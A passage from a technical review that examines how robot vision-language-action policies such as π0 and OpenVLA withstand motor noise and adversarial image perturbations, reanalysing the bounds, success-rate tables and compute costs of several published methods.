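The bound for action noise does not support that claim. The Δ terms come from the triangle inequality, which implies that after *N* updates, the policy's distance from the expert is at most its initial distance plus the sum of the sizes of its updates. These terms would be the same with perfect motors. Motor noise contributes a separate term, σ√d, which the paper calls irreducible. With σ = 0.1 and seven dimensions, this term is 0.26, however small the updates are.

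Taken literally, the bound is lowest when every Δ is zero, meaning no training. It includes every update as a possible move away from the expert, so it can't show how an update could make the policy better at handling noise.

Another problem is that *C* can be very large. With L_f = 1.05 and 200 steps, the factor (L_f)^H alone is about 17,000, while the success rate can't fall by more than 1. The bound also assumes that reward changes gradually with the state, but success in LIBERO is binary.

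The proof also has a gap. It compares the learner's and the expert's actions in the same state, although the disturbed robot and the expert's robot are by then in different states, so it leaves out the expert's reaction to the displacement. In the one-dimensional model, that reaction is *k*, which determines how much harm a motor error does.

Limiting the size of each policy update is still useful because noise can make a good action fail and a poor one succeed. A single batch of episodes may therefore move the policy in the wrong direction, and a smaller update reduces the resulting error. But the same limit slows improvement if the starting policy corrects a tenth of a displacement and needs to correct half.

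The penalty is also very weak in the reported settings. Its weight is 0.0005, so moving all seven components of an action by 0.1 adds only 0.000035 to the training loss, while advantages are around 1. PPO, the underlying algorithm, already removes the incentive to raise or lower an action's probability by more than 20% in one round.

Most of this literature uses "smoothness" in a different sense. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes SR2L, a method by Shen and colleagues that penalises differences between a policy's outputs in neighbouring states. This limits the effect of sensor noise but can increase the effect of motor noise, because the smoothest possible policy does not respond to a displacement and has k = 0. The penalty on λ carries the same risk, although Hongyin Zhang and colleagues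 apply it to the language model's internal representation instead of the image, to save memory.

### Results of the online method

Hongyin Zhang and colleagues tested each policy on forty LIBERO tasks from 50 starting situations each, with Gaussian noise on the commands. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 18.4 | 46.1 |
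| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.4 | 52.3 | 20.7 | 53.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 84.7 | 48.1 | 18.8 | 50.5 |
| Hongyin Zhang and colleagues' method | 88.5 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 54.8 |
| The same with a noise curriculum | 88.9 | 53.3 | 21.8 | 54.7 |

On average, the method is 4.3 points better than RIPT-VLA but only 1.3 points better than OpenVLA-OFT, which was trained without reinforcement learning. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of the 1.3-point difference is about 0.8 points, so the difference could well be due to chance. On the suite of long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate, OpenVLA-OFT scored 82.6% at the lowest noise level, while the method scored 77.2% without the curriculum and 81.6% with it.

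The comparison with RIPT-VLA shows most clearly that ordinary reinforcement learning made the policy less tolerant of noise, and that the new method undid this. It doesn't show which part of the method was responsible, because RIPT-VLA trains only on success or failure, and the new method adds noisy episodes, the ten extra rewards and both penalties. Removing either penalty lowered the success rate in an ablation, but that ablation covered only one suite and combined action noise with rotated images.

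The curriculum raises the noise when the policy often succeeds and lowers it when the policy often fails. With the published settings, the noise starts at zero and rises by at most 0.02 from one round to the next, so the last of the 12 rounds used at most 0.22. The tests at 0.3 therefore use more noise than this version was trained on.

The gains look much larger when rotated images are combined with action noise of 0.1. OpenVLA-OFT reached 69.5%, RIPT-VLA 78.2%, the new method 78.7%, and the new method with the curriculum 82.1%. But on the long tasks, RIPT-VLA completed 51.0% of episodes with rotated images alone and 72.2% with rotated images plus action noise, while the version with the curriculum rose from 55.6% to 77.6%. Noise should make the task harder, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the angle of rotation. I would put little weight on the combined result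 until someone explains the discrepancy.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

People can also demonstrate recoveries. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the demonstrator's commands during the demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator commands 0.40 and the robot executes 0.43. The next image shows the robot's hand slightly too far along, and the demonstrator steers it back. The dataset pairs the image of the displaced hand with this correction. Guo and colleagues' method would instead pair the original image with 0.43.

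The noise has to be large enough to cover the mistakes that the trained policy will make, but not so large that the demonstrator fails. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains how DART sets the level. The mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states that the policy will reach is at most

T · √(½ KL(policy's trajectories ‖ noisy demonstrator's trajectories)),

where *T* is the number of steps and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. A noiseless, deterministic demonstrator never takes the policy's slightly wrong actions, so the divergence is infinite and the bound says nothing. With Gaussian noise it becomes finite, and DART repeatedly adjusts the noise to resemble the policy's own errors. If the policy missed the demonstrator's action by 0.02 half the time and by 0.04 the other half, the matching standard deviation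 would be about 0.032.

When people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. Laskey and colleagues also compared it with DAgger, in which the unfinished policy acts and the expert labels the states it reaches. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the supervisor. Running such poor policies on a real robot could damage it.

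DART matches its noise to the policy's mistakes, so protecting against a motor fault would require choosing the noise for that fault. Random errors are straightforward, but a constant bias is harder because a policy like π0 acts on the current images and joint angles and has no record of what its earlier commands did. It can learn to steer back from a displaced position, but it can't detect the bias and subtract it in advance, so *e* in the model settles at 0.03/k instead of zero.

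### What the theory of continuous imitation assumes

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that copying demonstrations can go badly wrong even when conditions look easy. In their main theorem, the expert and the system's response to actions are both deterministic and smooth, though the learner doesn't know how the system responds. The system is also stable with or without the expert, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time.

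For some problems of this kind, a learner can make its error on the expert's own states small, at most proportional to some ε_n that falls as the number of demonstrations *n* grows. (This ε_n has nothing to do with the radius ε.) Yet for any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, there is a problem in the family where the error in execution is at least proportional to

min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)),

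where *L* and *M* limit how steep and how curved the policy is. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. A simple policy here is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that is the same in every state.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Whatever compromise the learner makes, small errors grow in one of the two systems.

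The result covers every algorithm that learns only from expert data, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. It also means that adding the same amount of noise to the policy's actions everywhere doesn't work in general. But the result is about the worst problem in a family, and it doesn't apply directly to π0, because π0's randomness depends on the observation and it commits to whole chunks of actions.

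In a simulation of the hard system, behaviour cloning with a squared loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better. Executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further because the policy reacted less often to its own mistakes, but chunks also delay its response to motor errors. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, which shows that this system is very unlike a robot that has to pick up a bowl.

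The stability assumption may also fail for a robot arm. An arm that receives target positions returns to its path after a push, roughly as the theorem requires, but one that receives movements stays displaced. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system can be unstable, error grows exponentially in the worst case for any policy and any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations.

Their positive result fits well with the use of disturbed demonstrations. If the expert is smooth and keeps the system stable, and the demonstrations cover the states around its path widely enough, plain behaviour cloning avoids the blow-up, even when the system would be unstable without the expert. Injecting noise is one way to get that coverage. The theorem does not give the amount of noise a particular robot needs, and it requires a demonstrator who can reliably bring the arm back.

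### A flow policy trained on recorded rewards

A model can learn the consequences of actions from a fixed dataset that contains varied actions and their outcomes. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) uses such a dataset, with a reward and a safety signal for every step. It trains a value network to estimate how much reward the robot can still collect without entering an unsafe state. A flow-matching network learns the actions in the dataset, and a second network learns to produce similar actions in one step while favouring those with a high value.

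They then added Gaussian noise to the finished policy's actions, with a standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of the largest permitted action. They ran 100 episodes per setting for each of five training seeds, on a simulated boat and two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Safety violations rose only mildly at small and moderate noise levels. Reward fell more noticeably, but the drop was significant only under the strongest noise.

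These results are weak evidence about manipulation. The tasks measure accumulated reward and safety violations rather than completed episodes, and a running robot that stumbles still collects reward, whereas a gripper that misses its handle fails. The policy also receives the robot's state directly instead of inferring it from images, and it picks a new action at every step, so it can respond to an error immediately.

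The boat test is also mild, because 20% noise has little effect on the boat's position. The boat's largest action is 1 and a time step is 0.005, so noise of 0.2 moves it by about 0.001 per step. Over the 400 steps of a recorded trajectory, independent errors add up to a standard deviation of only 0.02, even if the policy never corrects them. The obstacles have a radius of 0.4. A constant bias of 0.2 would move the boat by that much over the same 400 steps.

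Tayal and colleagues state that they did not train for disturbances. Their theory assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state. A robust version would need the worst result that could follow each action, but the dataset records only one result for each.

### What each method needs

| Method | Practice episodes | Reward | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | None | No | Existing recordings only |
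| Tessler and colleagues | Many, with the adversary | Yes | No |
| Hongyin Zhang and colleagues | Yes, with noise | Yes | Recordings for the starting policy |
| Laskey and colleagues | None by the policy | No | Yes, working under noise |
| Tayal and colleagues | None | Yes, recorded with the data | No, but varied data |

Practice episodes usually run in a simulator, because an untrained policy facing an adversary could damage a real arm. The simulator has to reproduce the motor fault as well as the task. Fine-tuning a VLA this way takes a manageable amount of compute, about 24 hours on one GPU according to Hongyin Zhang and colleagues. It also requires a definition of success that a program can check. LIBERO provides one for its tasks, but someone would have to write one for a real kitchen.

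Offline reinforcement learning trains without further interaction with the environment, so its dataset must already cover bad situations. Tayal and colleagues' boat dataset covers many of them because it consists of random actions from random starting points. A set of 50 successful demonstrations per task covers hardly any, and adding rewards to it would not change that.

For a team that already records demonstrations by remote control, disturbing some of them seems the easiest way to collect examples of recovery. It needs no reward or simulator, and the operator is already there. Perturbing the labels is most attractive when a team has only someone else's finished dataset and so can't disturb the demonstrations.

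## Measured protection against action noise, and its price

Perturbing the labels needs no new data, so even modest protection could be worth having. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested their full method under 17 kinds of disturbance in LIBERO and then on a real arm. In simulation, the method raised π0's average success rate under action noise from 44.5% to 53.3%, while its success rate without disturbances fell from 96.0% to 95.5%.

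### How fragile π0 is without the training

Guo and colleagues first tested the unmodified π0 with increasing action noise. At a noise level of 0.05 it completed 52.4% of episodes, and at 0.1 it failed completely. Commands run from −1 to 1, so these levels are 2.5% and 5% of the range. They point out that reinforcement learning researchers often set action noise at 0.1 or higher.

Disturbances to images and instructions caused trouble only at higher levels, and Guo and colleagues conclude that action is the most fragile modality. That ranking depends on their scale, which expresses every disturbance as a percentage of the largest value its modality allows. There's no reason to equate 5% of a motor's range with 5% of a pixel's. At the fixed sizes in their main tests, some image disturbances did more damage than any motor error. π0 completed 20.8% of episodes with a tenth of the pixels dead,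 compared with 23.0% under a constant motor bias. OpenVLA completed 0.8% under Gaussian image noise, compared with 7.4% in its worst result under action noise.

The main tests use the five kinds of action noise described earlier: uniform noise of up to 0.04, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, a constant bias of 0.03, random flips to an extreme value, and sudden spikes of 1. In the flip and spike tests, each of a command's seven components has a 5% chance of being hit, so the noise affects about 30% of commands, or roughly five of the 16 that π0 executes between images.

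These results are hard to reconcile. π0 completed 31.4% of episodes under Gaussian noise of 0.3, but none at 0.1 in the earlier test. That test probably used uniform noise, since its 52.4% at 0.05 is consistent with the 63.5% that π0 scored under uniform noise of 0.04. But uniform noise of up to 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, about a fifth of that of the Gaussian noise, so it should not have caused more failures.

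The 31.4% result under Gaussian noise of 0.3 looks believable next to results from Hongyin Zhang and colleagues. In their LIBERO tests, π0 completed 77.5% of episodes under Gaussian noise of 0.1 and 18.4% at 0.3. This makes it less likely that 0.3 is a misprint for something smaller, and the uniform-noise results look too low instead. The program may draw the uniform noise once per chunk instead of once per command. The noise would then act like a bias, and its sum over 16 commands would have a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.09.

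The printed formula for spikes is also odd because it makes every spike positive, which would add an average drift of 0.05 per command. The fully trained model did much better under spikes (59.7%) than under the smaller bias of 0.03 (42.3%), so the program probably uses both positive and negative spikes.

Anyone repeating the tests should check the evaluation code for the noise sizes and how often it draws the noise. These details affect comparisons between kinds of noise, but not comparisons between models under the same noise.

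### What each part of the training adds

Guo and colleagues also trained two partial versions of their method, one with only the action term (the loss on worst-case perturbed actions) and one with only the input term (the loss on disturbed images and instructions). The table gives success rates in per cent, and the means are arithmetic means of the separate results.

| Disturbance | π0 | Action term only | Input term only | Both terms |
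|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Uniform noise | 63.5 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.4 | 36.3 | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| Mean of bias, flips and spikes | 42.5 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 53.6 |
| Mean of all five action noises | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |

The action term alone gives 8.3 of the 8.8 points that the full method gains under action noise, so the input term adds almost nothing for a team that cares only about motor errors.

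If each success rate comes from 2,000 episodes, 50 on each of 40 tasks, as in Hongyin Zhang and colleagues' tests, the difference between two averages over five noises has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The half-point difference between the action term alone and the full method could easily be chance, but the 4.3-point difference between the action term alone and the input term alone is very unlikely to be. This standard error covers only random variation between episodes. Two training runs with the same settings can also produce policies of different quality, and only repeated runs would show by how much.

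The input term raises the average under action noise by 4.0 points although it never perturbs an action. The separate gains from the action and input terms, 8.3 and 4.0 points, sum to 12.3, but the full method gains only 8.8. Guo and colleagues explain the input term's effect by better generalisation to the unfamiliar states that follow a motor error. That seems reasonable, and the overlap in gains suggests that the action term also works partly as a general regulariser rather than as specific preparation for motor errors.

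Of the disturbances that neither training term resembles, external force is the closest to a motor disturbance. In this test, the simulated robot is pushed with a force of 200 newtons for about five time steps, at random intervals of 40 to 50 steps. π0 completed 37.1% of episodes, the model with only the action term 39.0%, and the full method 40.8%. The full method's 3.7-point gain over π0 is less than half the average gain under action noise.

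### Why constant bias improves most

The full method raised the success rate under constant bias from 23.0% to 42.3%. This increase accounts for 19.3 of the 44 percentage points gained in total across the five types of noise. The success rate rose by 4.6 points under Gaussian noise and 6.3 points under uniform noise.

The policy probably didn't do well under a bias of 0.03 in every component just because it had trained on the test. The search could choose that bias during training, since it lies just within the radius, but this shifted only the action labels and didn't show the policy an arm that had been shifted. Results with other radii also give that explanation little support. A model trained with a radius of 0.015, half the size of the bias, averaged 51.8% under the five noises, only 1.5 points less than with a radius of 0.03. Even if that whole shortfall came from the bias test, the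 model would have completed about 35% of those episodes, still far more than π0.

The OpenVLA version also performed better under noise larger than it was trained on. Training moves a label by at most one bin, while a bias of 0.03 is nearly four bins. Under that bias, the trained model completed 24.9% of episodes, compared with 11.8% for the original.

A better explanation may be that any improvement in how the policy corrects a displaced arm helps it handle bias. In the earlier one-dimensional model, the policy corrects a fraction *k* of the displacement at each step. Raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the effect of a constant bias to a fifth but only halves the typical effect of random error. Any training that makes the policy more responsive should therefore improve performance most under bias, even if it doesn't perturb actions. Consistent with this, the input term alone achieved about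 two-thirds of the action term's gain under bias.

Measuring *k* would test this. One could displace the simulated hand by a known distance during an episode, switch off all noise, and record how quickly each policy brings it back.

### The average over all 17 disturbances

Guo and colleagues' headline result is an average over the five action noises, six image disturbances, three changes to the environment and three kinds of altered instruction. π0 averaged 62.6%, the comparison method BYOVLA 64.0% and the full method 76.6%. Hancock and colleagues designed BYOVLA to make VLAs robust to visual distractions. It finds the parts of an image that influence the policy but don't matter for the task, and paints over them before the policy sees the image. The 12.6-point gain that Guo and colleagues advertise is over BYOVLA, and the gain over π0 is 14.0 points.

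Summed over the 17 disturbances, the full method gains 238 points over π0, but only 44 of them come from the five action noises. Dead pixels alone contribute 73, where the success rate rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. The model with only the input term already reached 90.8% on dead pixels, so the action term isn't responsible for that jump. The input term also seems to train on the same kinds of disturbance that the tests use, so these results don't show how well the method works on kinds of image damage it wasn't trained on.

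With only the action term, the average over all 17 disturbances rises 2.2 points, to 64.8%, but individual results change more, in both directions. The model does better under every kind of action noise with a separate result in the table above, and its success rate with dead pixels doubles to 40.8%. Excluding those and the external push leaves ten disturbances, all of images, scenes or instructions, on which the model averages about 2.6 points worse than π0. Its success rate falls from 73.3% to 64.1% with rotated images and from 61.7% to 53.9% with altered colours. A team that installed this version to cope with a worn motor could therefore lose some tolerance to a knocked camera.

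The results for altered instructions are stranger. Guo and colleagues tested synonyms, rearranged sentences and "adversarial prompts", which add typing errors and irrelevant remarks. These are some of the success rates in per cent:

| Instructions | π0 | Action term only | Input term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged sentences | 84.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial prompts | 79.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 80.2 |

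Training on perturbed inputs alone made the policy worse at following perturbed instructions, and training on perturbed actions alone made it slightly worse. Training on both made it better than π0, by 9.2 points for rearranged sentences. With synonyms, the policy scored 77.7% when trained on perturbed inputs alone and 91.3% when trained on both.

Guo and colleagues point out that the full method beats both partial versions on 14 of the 17 disturbances, and infer that robustness in one modality helps in others. They may be right, but adding the action term to the input term raised the three instruction results by 11 points on average and the action-noise results by only 4.8. This is odd, because the action term perturbs actions and not instructions. Chance differences between training runs could produce a similar pattern. If reruns of the same recipe can differ by five or ten points on instructions,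 some of the gains under action noise are also in doubt. Three runs of each version would probably be enough to show whether chance explains the pattern.

Guo and colleagues also combined disturbances, drawing one at random from those that affect the policy's input and one from those that affect its output. The full method's success rate was 14.5 points higher than π0's and 10.4 points higher than BYOVLA's (p < 0.001 in a paired test). All the policies faced the same random combinations, so the comparison is fair. The result is evidence that the protection still works when faults occur together, as they would on an ageing robot.

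### Results with OpenVLA

OpenVLA was much more fragile to begin with:

| Action noise | OpenVLA (%) | Guo and colleagues' method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 11.8 | 24.9 | 13.1 |
| Uniform noise | 25.4 | 37.6 | 12.2 |
| Sudden spikes | 22.2 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| Random flips | 21.6 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.4 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 17.7 | 25.4 | 7.7 |

The average gain over OpenVLA is close to the 8.8 points for π0, and the bias test again improves most. BYOVLA averaged 17.4% on the same tests, so it gave no protection against motor errors. The success rate under an external push rose from 15.0% to 18.2%. The method was designed around flow matching, so similar gains on a policy that doesn't use it are encouraging, although three-quarters of the episodes with action noise still fail.

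The similarity also casts doubt on the theory behind the action term. A token-based policy has no partly noisy action to shift and no velocity field to smooth, and the permitted change is much smaller. If the gains are still about as large, they probably come from something the two versions share, such as the input term or a general resistance to overfitting. The OpenVLA comparison doesn't test the action term alone, so it can't separate these explanations.

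The average over all 17 disturbances rose from 34.4% to 47.6%. Gaussian image noise (0.8% to 60.9%) and dead pixels (21.6% to 68.9%) account for nearly half of that improvement.

### Tests on a real arm

The real robot was a Fairino FR5 arm with one camera beside it and another on its wrist. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks: putting a blue bowl on a blue plate, doing the same with bowls and plates of random colours, putting bread on a plate, and placing a green cup next to a green plate.

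The researchers disturbed the robot arm's actions by altering the motor calibration and interfering with the serial link that carries the commands. For the other modalities, they added neon light and irrelevant objects, corrupted the images as in simulation, and used speech recognition to transcribe spoken instructions with dialect or odd word order. They left out external pushes, which could have damaged the arm. Each policy had ten trials per task for each of the four modalities, for a total of 40 trials per task and 160 overall.

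On the blue bowl task with 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 15 of 40 trials (37.5%) and the full method in 37 (92.5%). With 100 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 26 of 40 trials (65%) and the full method in 38 (95%). Forty trials is a small sample, but these differences are too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence intervals with 25 demonstrations are about 24–53% for π0 and 80–97% for the full method. With 100 demonstrations, they are about 50–78% and 83–99%.

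In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, Guo and colleagues report an advantage over π0 of 65.6 points with 25 demonstrations and 30 points with abundant ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over four tasks, while the second matches the result on the blue bowl task. On that task, the advantage was 55 points with 25 demonstrations, and four times as many demonstrations cut it by a little under half.

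We can learn very little about worst-case action noise from these trials, because only ten of the 40 on each task disturbed the actions. On the blue bowl task, the full method had 22 more successes than π0, and at least 12 of those must have come from trials with disturbed images, scenes or instructions. Over all four tasks, the 65.6-point difference amounts to 105 more successes, and at least 65 of those must have come from trials without motor errors. The arm also ran the full method, not the version with the action term alone, so even the successes under motor errors could be due to the input term.

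Testing the same policies without disturbances would help to interpret the 55-point gap. Guo and colleagues suspect that π0 overfits when trained on only 25 demonstrations. If so, it may struggle even without disturbances, and part of the gap would reflect how well each policy learned the task rather than how well it copes with disturbance.

In the descriptions of failures under action noise, π0 and BYOVLA often missed their grip on the bowl and sometimes knocked it over. The trained policy's hand still shook slightly but ended up in the right place. The policy may have learned to recover from small displacements, or it may simply have learned the grasp better.

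### The cost in clean success

Guo and colleagues trained the full method with three radii and compared the results with unmodified π0:

| Radius | Clean success (%) | Mean success under action noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (π0) | 96.0 | 44.5 |
| 0.015 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.03 | 95.5 | 53.3 |
| 0.06 | 93.9 | 53.2 |

At the recommended radius of 0.03, the clean success rate is half a point lower, which is within chance for 2,000 episodes per figure. Doubling the radius lowers the rate by another 1.6 points and adds no further protection. The total drop from 96.0% to 93.9% means that failures rise from 4.0% of episodes to 6.1%, so someone running a robot all day would see about 50% more failures.

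The model trained with the input term alone is a better zero-radius baseline than π0, which is in the first row. The figures for a radius of 0.03 are identical to those of the full method, so the trained models in this comparison presumably all include the input term, which π0 lacks. The input-only model had a clean success rate of 94.9% and averaged 48.5% under action noise. Adding the action term at a radius of 0.03 raises the average under noise by 4.8 points and clean success by 0.6 points. On these figures, any small loss of clean success in the full method comes from the input term, since the action term alone left clean success at 96.0%, the same as π0.

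Whether a small loss is worth accepting depends on how often motors misbehave. Take the half point at face value and suppose that faults like those in the tests affect a share *q* of episodes. Training with a radius of 0.03 then pays off if

8.8q > 0.5(1 − q),

which holds when *q* is above about 5%. With a radius of 0.06, the threshold is about 19%. A robot with a permanently miscalibrated joint is far above both. For one that suffers a fault once a month, recalibration is the better answer.

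### The cost in computing

Searching for perturbations adds computation to each training update. A forward pass runs the network to compute the loss. A backward pass then computes gradients, either for the network's weights, to update them, or for a perturbation, to make it more harmful. A backward pass for the weights takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, and a backward pass for a perturbation takes roughly as much as one forward pass. The following counts are calculated from a literal reading of Guo and colleagues' pseudocode, with three search steps for each term.

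| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes for perturbations | Backward passes for weights | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With random action noise | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With the action term | 4 | 3 | 2 | about 3.7 |
| Full method | 7 | 6 | 3 | about 6.3 |

The full method needs two more forward passes if the program recomputes each loss after the last search step. The rule also leaves out what Guo and colleagues saved by training the vision-language part with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so most weights need no gradients of their own.

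A careful implementation could compute the action term with much less compute. The search for δ changes only the partly noisy action, while the images and the instruction stay the same, so the program could run π0's 3-billion-weight vision-language model once and repeat only the 300-million-weight action expert at each search step. The search for the input term changes the pixels, so it has to rerun the whole network at each step.

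The finished policy needs no more computation to run than π0, since it has the same architecture, and it also takes about 11 seconds per episode. Guo and colleagues advertise inference 50.6 times as fast as that of "existing visual-robust VLAs", but they compare it only with BYOVLA, which is slow because it analyses which parts of the image influence the policy and repeatedly calls external models to edit them. By that ratio, BYOVLA would need more than nine minutes per episode.

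### Experiments that would settle the main questions

The most important missing control is a model trained with random action noise of the same size. It would be trained like the version with the action term alone, except that each component of δ would be set randomly to +0.03 or −0.03. If this model also averaged around 52.8% under action noise, searching for the worst-case noise would be pointless, and training could use roughly half the compute. If it did no better than π0, Guo and colleagues' case for worst-case noise would be much stronger.

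The effect of ordinary fine-tuning also needs to be measured separately. Guo and colleagues tested the public π0 checkpoint in their study of fragility, and trained their own models for 30,000 updates with LoRA. They write that all baselines use the same hyperparameters, but it is unclear whether the π0 in the main comparison had the same fine-tuning. If it didn't, LoRA itself might explain some of the gain, since it limits how far a network can move from what it learned in pretraining. A run with LoRA but neither of the two extra terms would test this.

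The tests also lack worst-case noise. Searching every possible sequence of motor errors is infeasible, but testing constant biases would be a manageable start. Guo and colleagues tested only a bias of +0.03 in all seven components. Allowing each component to be either +0.03 or −0.03 gives 128 combinations. At 50 episodes per combination and 11 seconds per episode, testing them all would take about 20 hours for one policy on one task. The lowest of 128 success rates will partly reflect bad luck, so the worst combination would need a second run with new episodes. If the trained policy still did clearly better than π0, each under its own worst combination, that would be some evidence of worst-case robustness, at least against constant errors.

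Later benchmarks don't fill the gap. *LIBERO-Plus* varies the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot starting position, instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise, but it doesn't add errors to the commands. Its altered starting positions could still be useful, because a policy that has gotten better at correcting a displaced arm should also do better when the arm starts in the wrong place.

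*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tests π0 and two other VLAs on 80 simulated household tasks with visual, language and object changes, and likewise does not alter the commands. Its "hard success rate" counts an episode only if the robot finishes the task without moving any other object by more than a centimetre, turning one by more than 0.1 radians or pressing on the furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. This would be a good measure for action noise too, because LIBERO's success rate includes episodes in which the policy reaches the plate despite a bad motor but knocks a cup off the table on the way.

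## Cost and transfer in adversarial training on camera images

Most of the evidence on worst-case action noise comes from one set of experiments. Work on perturbed camera images is older and covers more robots, and some of these studies tested specifically for harm to ordinary performance. The perturbation in these studies changes the policy's input images, while the demonstrated action remains the label.

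### A warning from a small mobile robot

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argue that for a robot, it matters where the errors from adversarial training occur as well as how much accuracy it loses. They define three kinds of error using η, the threshold above which a loss is unacceptable. A transient error, such as one misread camera frame, is a loss above η on a single input surrounded by inputs with losses below η. A systematic error is a loss above η on every input. A conditional error is an average loss above η in one region of inputs and below η elsewhere, so the robot fails only in certain situations.

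Their theorem covers a generalisation that they call safety-domain training. It replaces the small box around each training image with any set of inputs D, and gives the whole set one label z. For example, D could contain every laser scan with an object within 20 cm, and z could be any movement except forward. Training minimises

average loss on the data + λ · average over the sets of [ max over x in D of L(z, f(x)) ]

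until the worst loss on any set is at most δ. Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected loss inside the sets is then no higher than the expected loss outside them.

Training continued until no loss inside the sets exceeded δ. For inputs outside the sets, the proof assumes that the loss on new data is at least the training loss, and that the training loss is at least δ. It also assumes that the sets lie within the range of the data and that any training example inside a set has the same label as the set.

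The theorem therefore follows almost directly from its assumptions. It compares two regions for the same network, so it can't show that safety-domain training made the outside region worse than ordinary training would have. Lechner and colleagues further assume that distant examples don't affect each other and that retraining alone creates no new errors, and they argue from this that any damage should lie close to the sets.

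They tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises the gestures that switch following on and off, and a second turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. They trained the gesture network on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, by up to 0, 1 or 2 of the 256 levels in each colour channel:

| Radius | Accuracy on perturbed training images | Accuracy on clean validation images | Misread gestures in seven test scenarios |
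|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

People cannot see a change of two levels. The 18 errors occurred across all seven scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues classify them as transient.

The laser network was trained with a certified method, which computes an upper bound on the worst loss instead of searching for it. The ordinary network passed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks were immune to this attack, but passed only five, four and none of the scenarios at three increasingly strict levels of the safety rule. At the first two levels, the robot failed only while driving forward, close to the border of the forbidden region, as the theory predicts.

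The camera result is weaker evidence against adversarial training than the paper's title suggests. To avoid overfitting on 1,825 images, Lechner and colleagues trained only the last few layers of a ResNet50, an image network with 24 million weights, so the earlier layers stayed as sensitive to small pixel changes as before. Training at radius 2 lowered the network's accuracy on clean images without making it resistant to the perturbation. It classified 32.5% of the perturbed training images correctly, while always answering "idle" would have achieved about 45%.

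### Larger networks

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models on three tasks to test whether newer methods improve the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay, and adversarial weight perturbation, which adds worst-case noise to the network's weights during training. They concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

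This sounds as if a robot gives up ten points of accuracy for each point of robustness, but the comparison is a different one. The newer methods improved results by single-digit percentages over older adversarial training, and the accuracy lost to adversarial training was about ten times as large as those improvements. On the gesture task, with all layers trained and five runs per setting, the actual exchange was much better:

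| Model and training | Accuracy under attack, radius 8 | Accuracy on new clean images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50, radius 2 | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| Largest transformer, ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Largest transformer, radius 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| Largest transformer, radius 8 with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Adversarial training didn't lower the clean accuracy of the largest transformer, which has 304 million weights, in the settings shown. The best ordinary model, a small transformer, had 94.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under attack. The most robust model's accuracy is about 5 points lower on clean images and 89 points higher under attack.

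The driving task supports the pessimistic conclusion better. Networks learned to steer a simulated car from camera images, using recordings of a human driver in summer and winter. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 test runs in those seasons without leaving the road, while no network trained with a large perturbation radius could drive safely. In autumn and at night, which the training data did not include, adversarial training made every type of model worse. These networks had at most 7.7 million weights and apparently were trained from scratch.

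Enlarging the certified laser network also helped little. With 16 times as many weights, it reached 78.7% validation accuracy at the lowest safety level, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training.

### What recent policies pay

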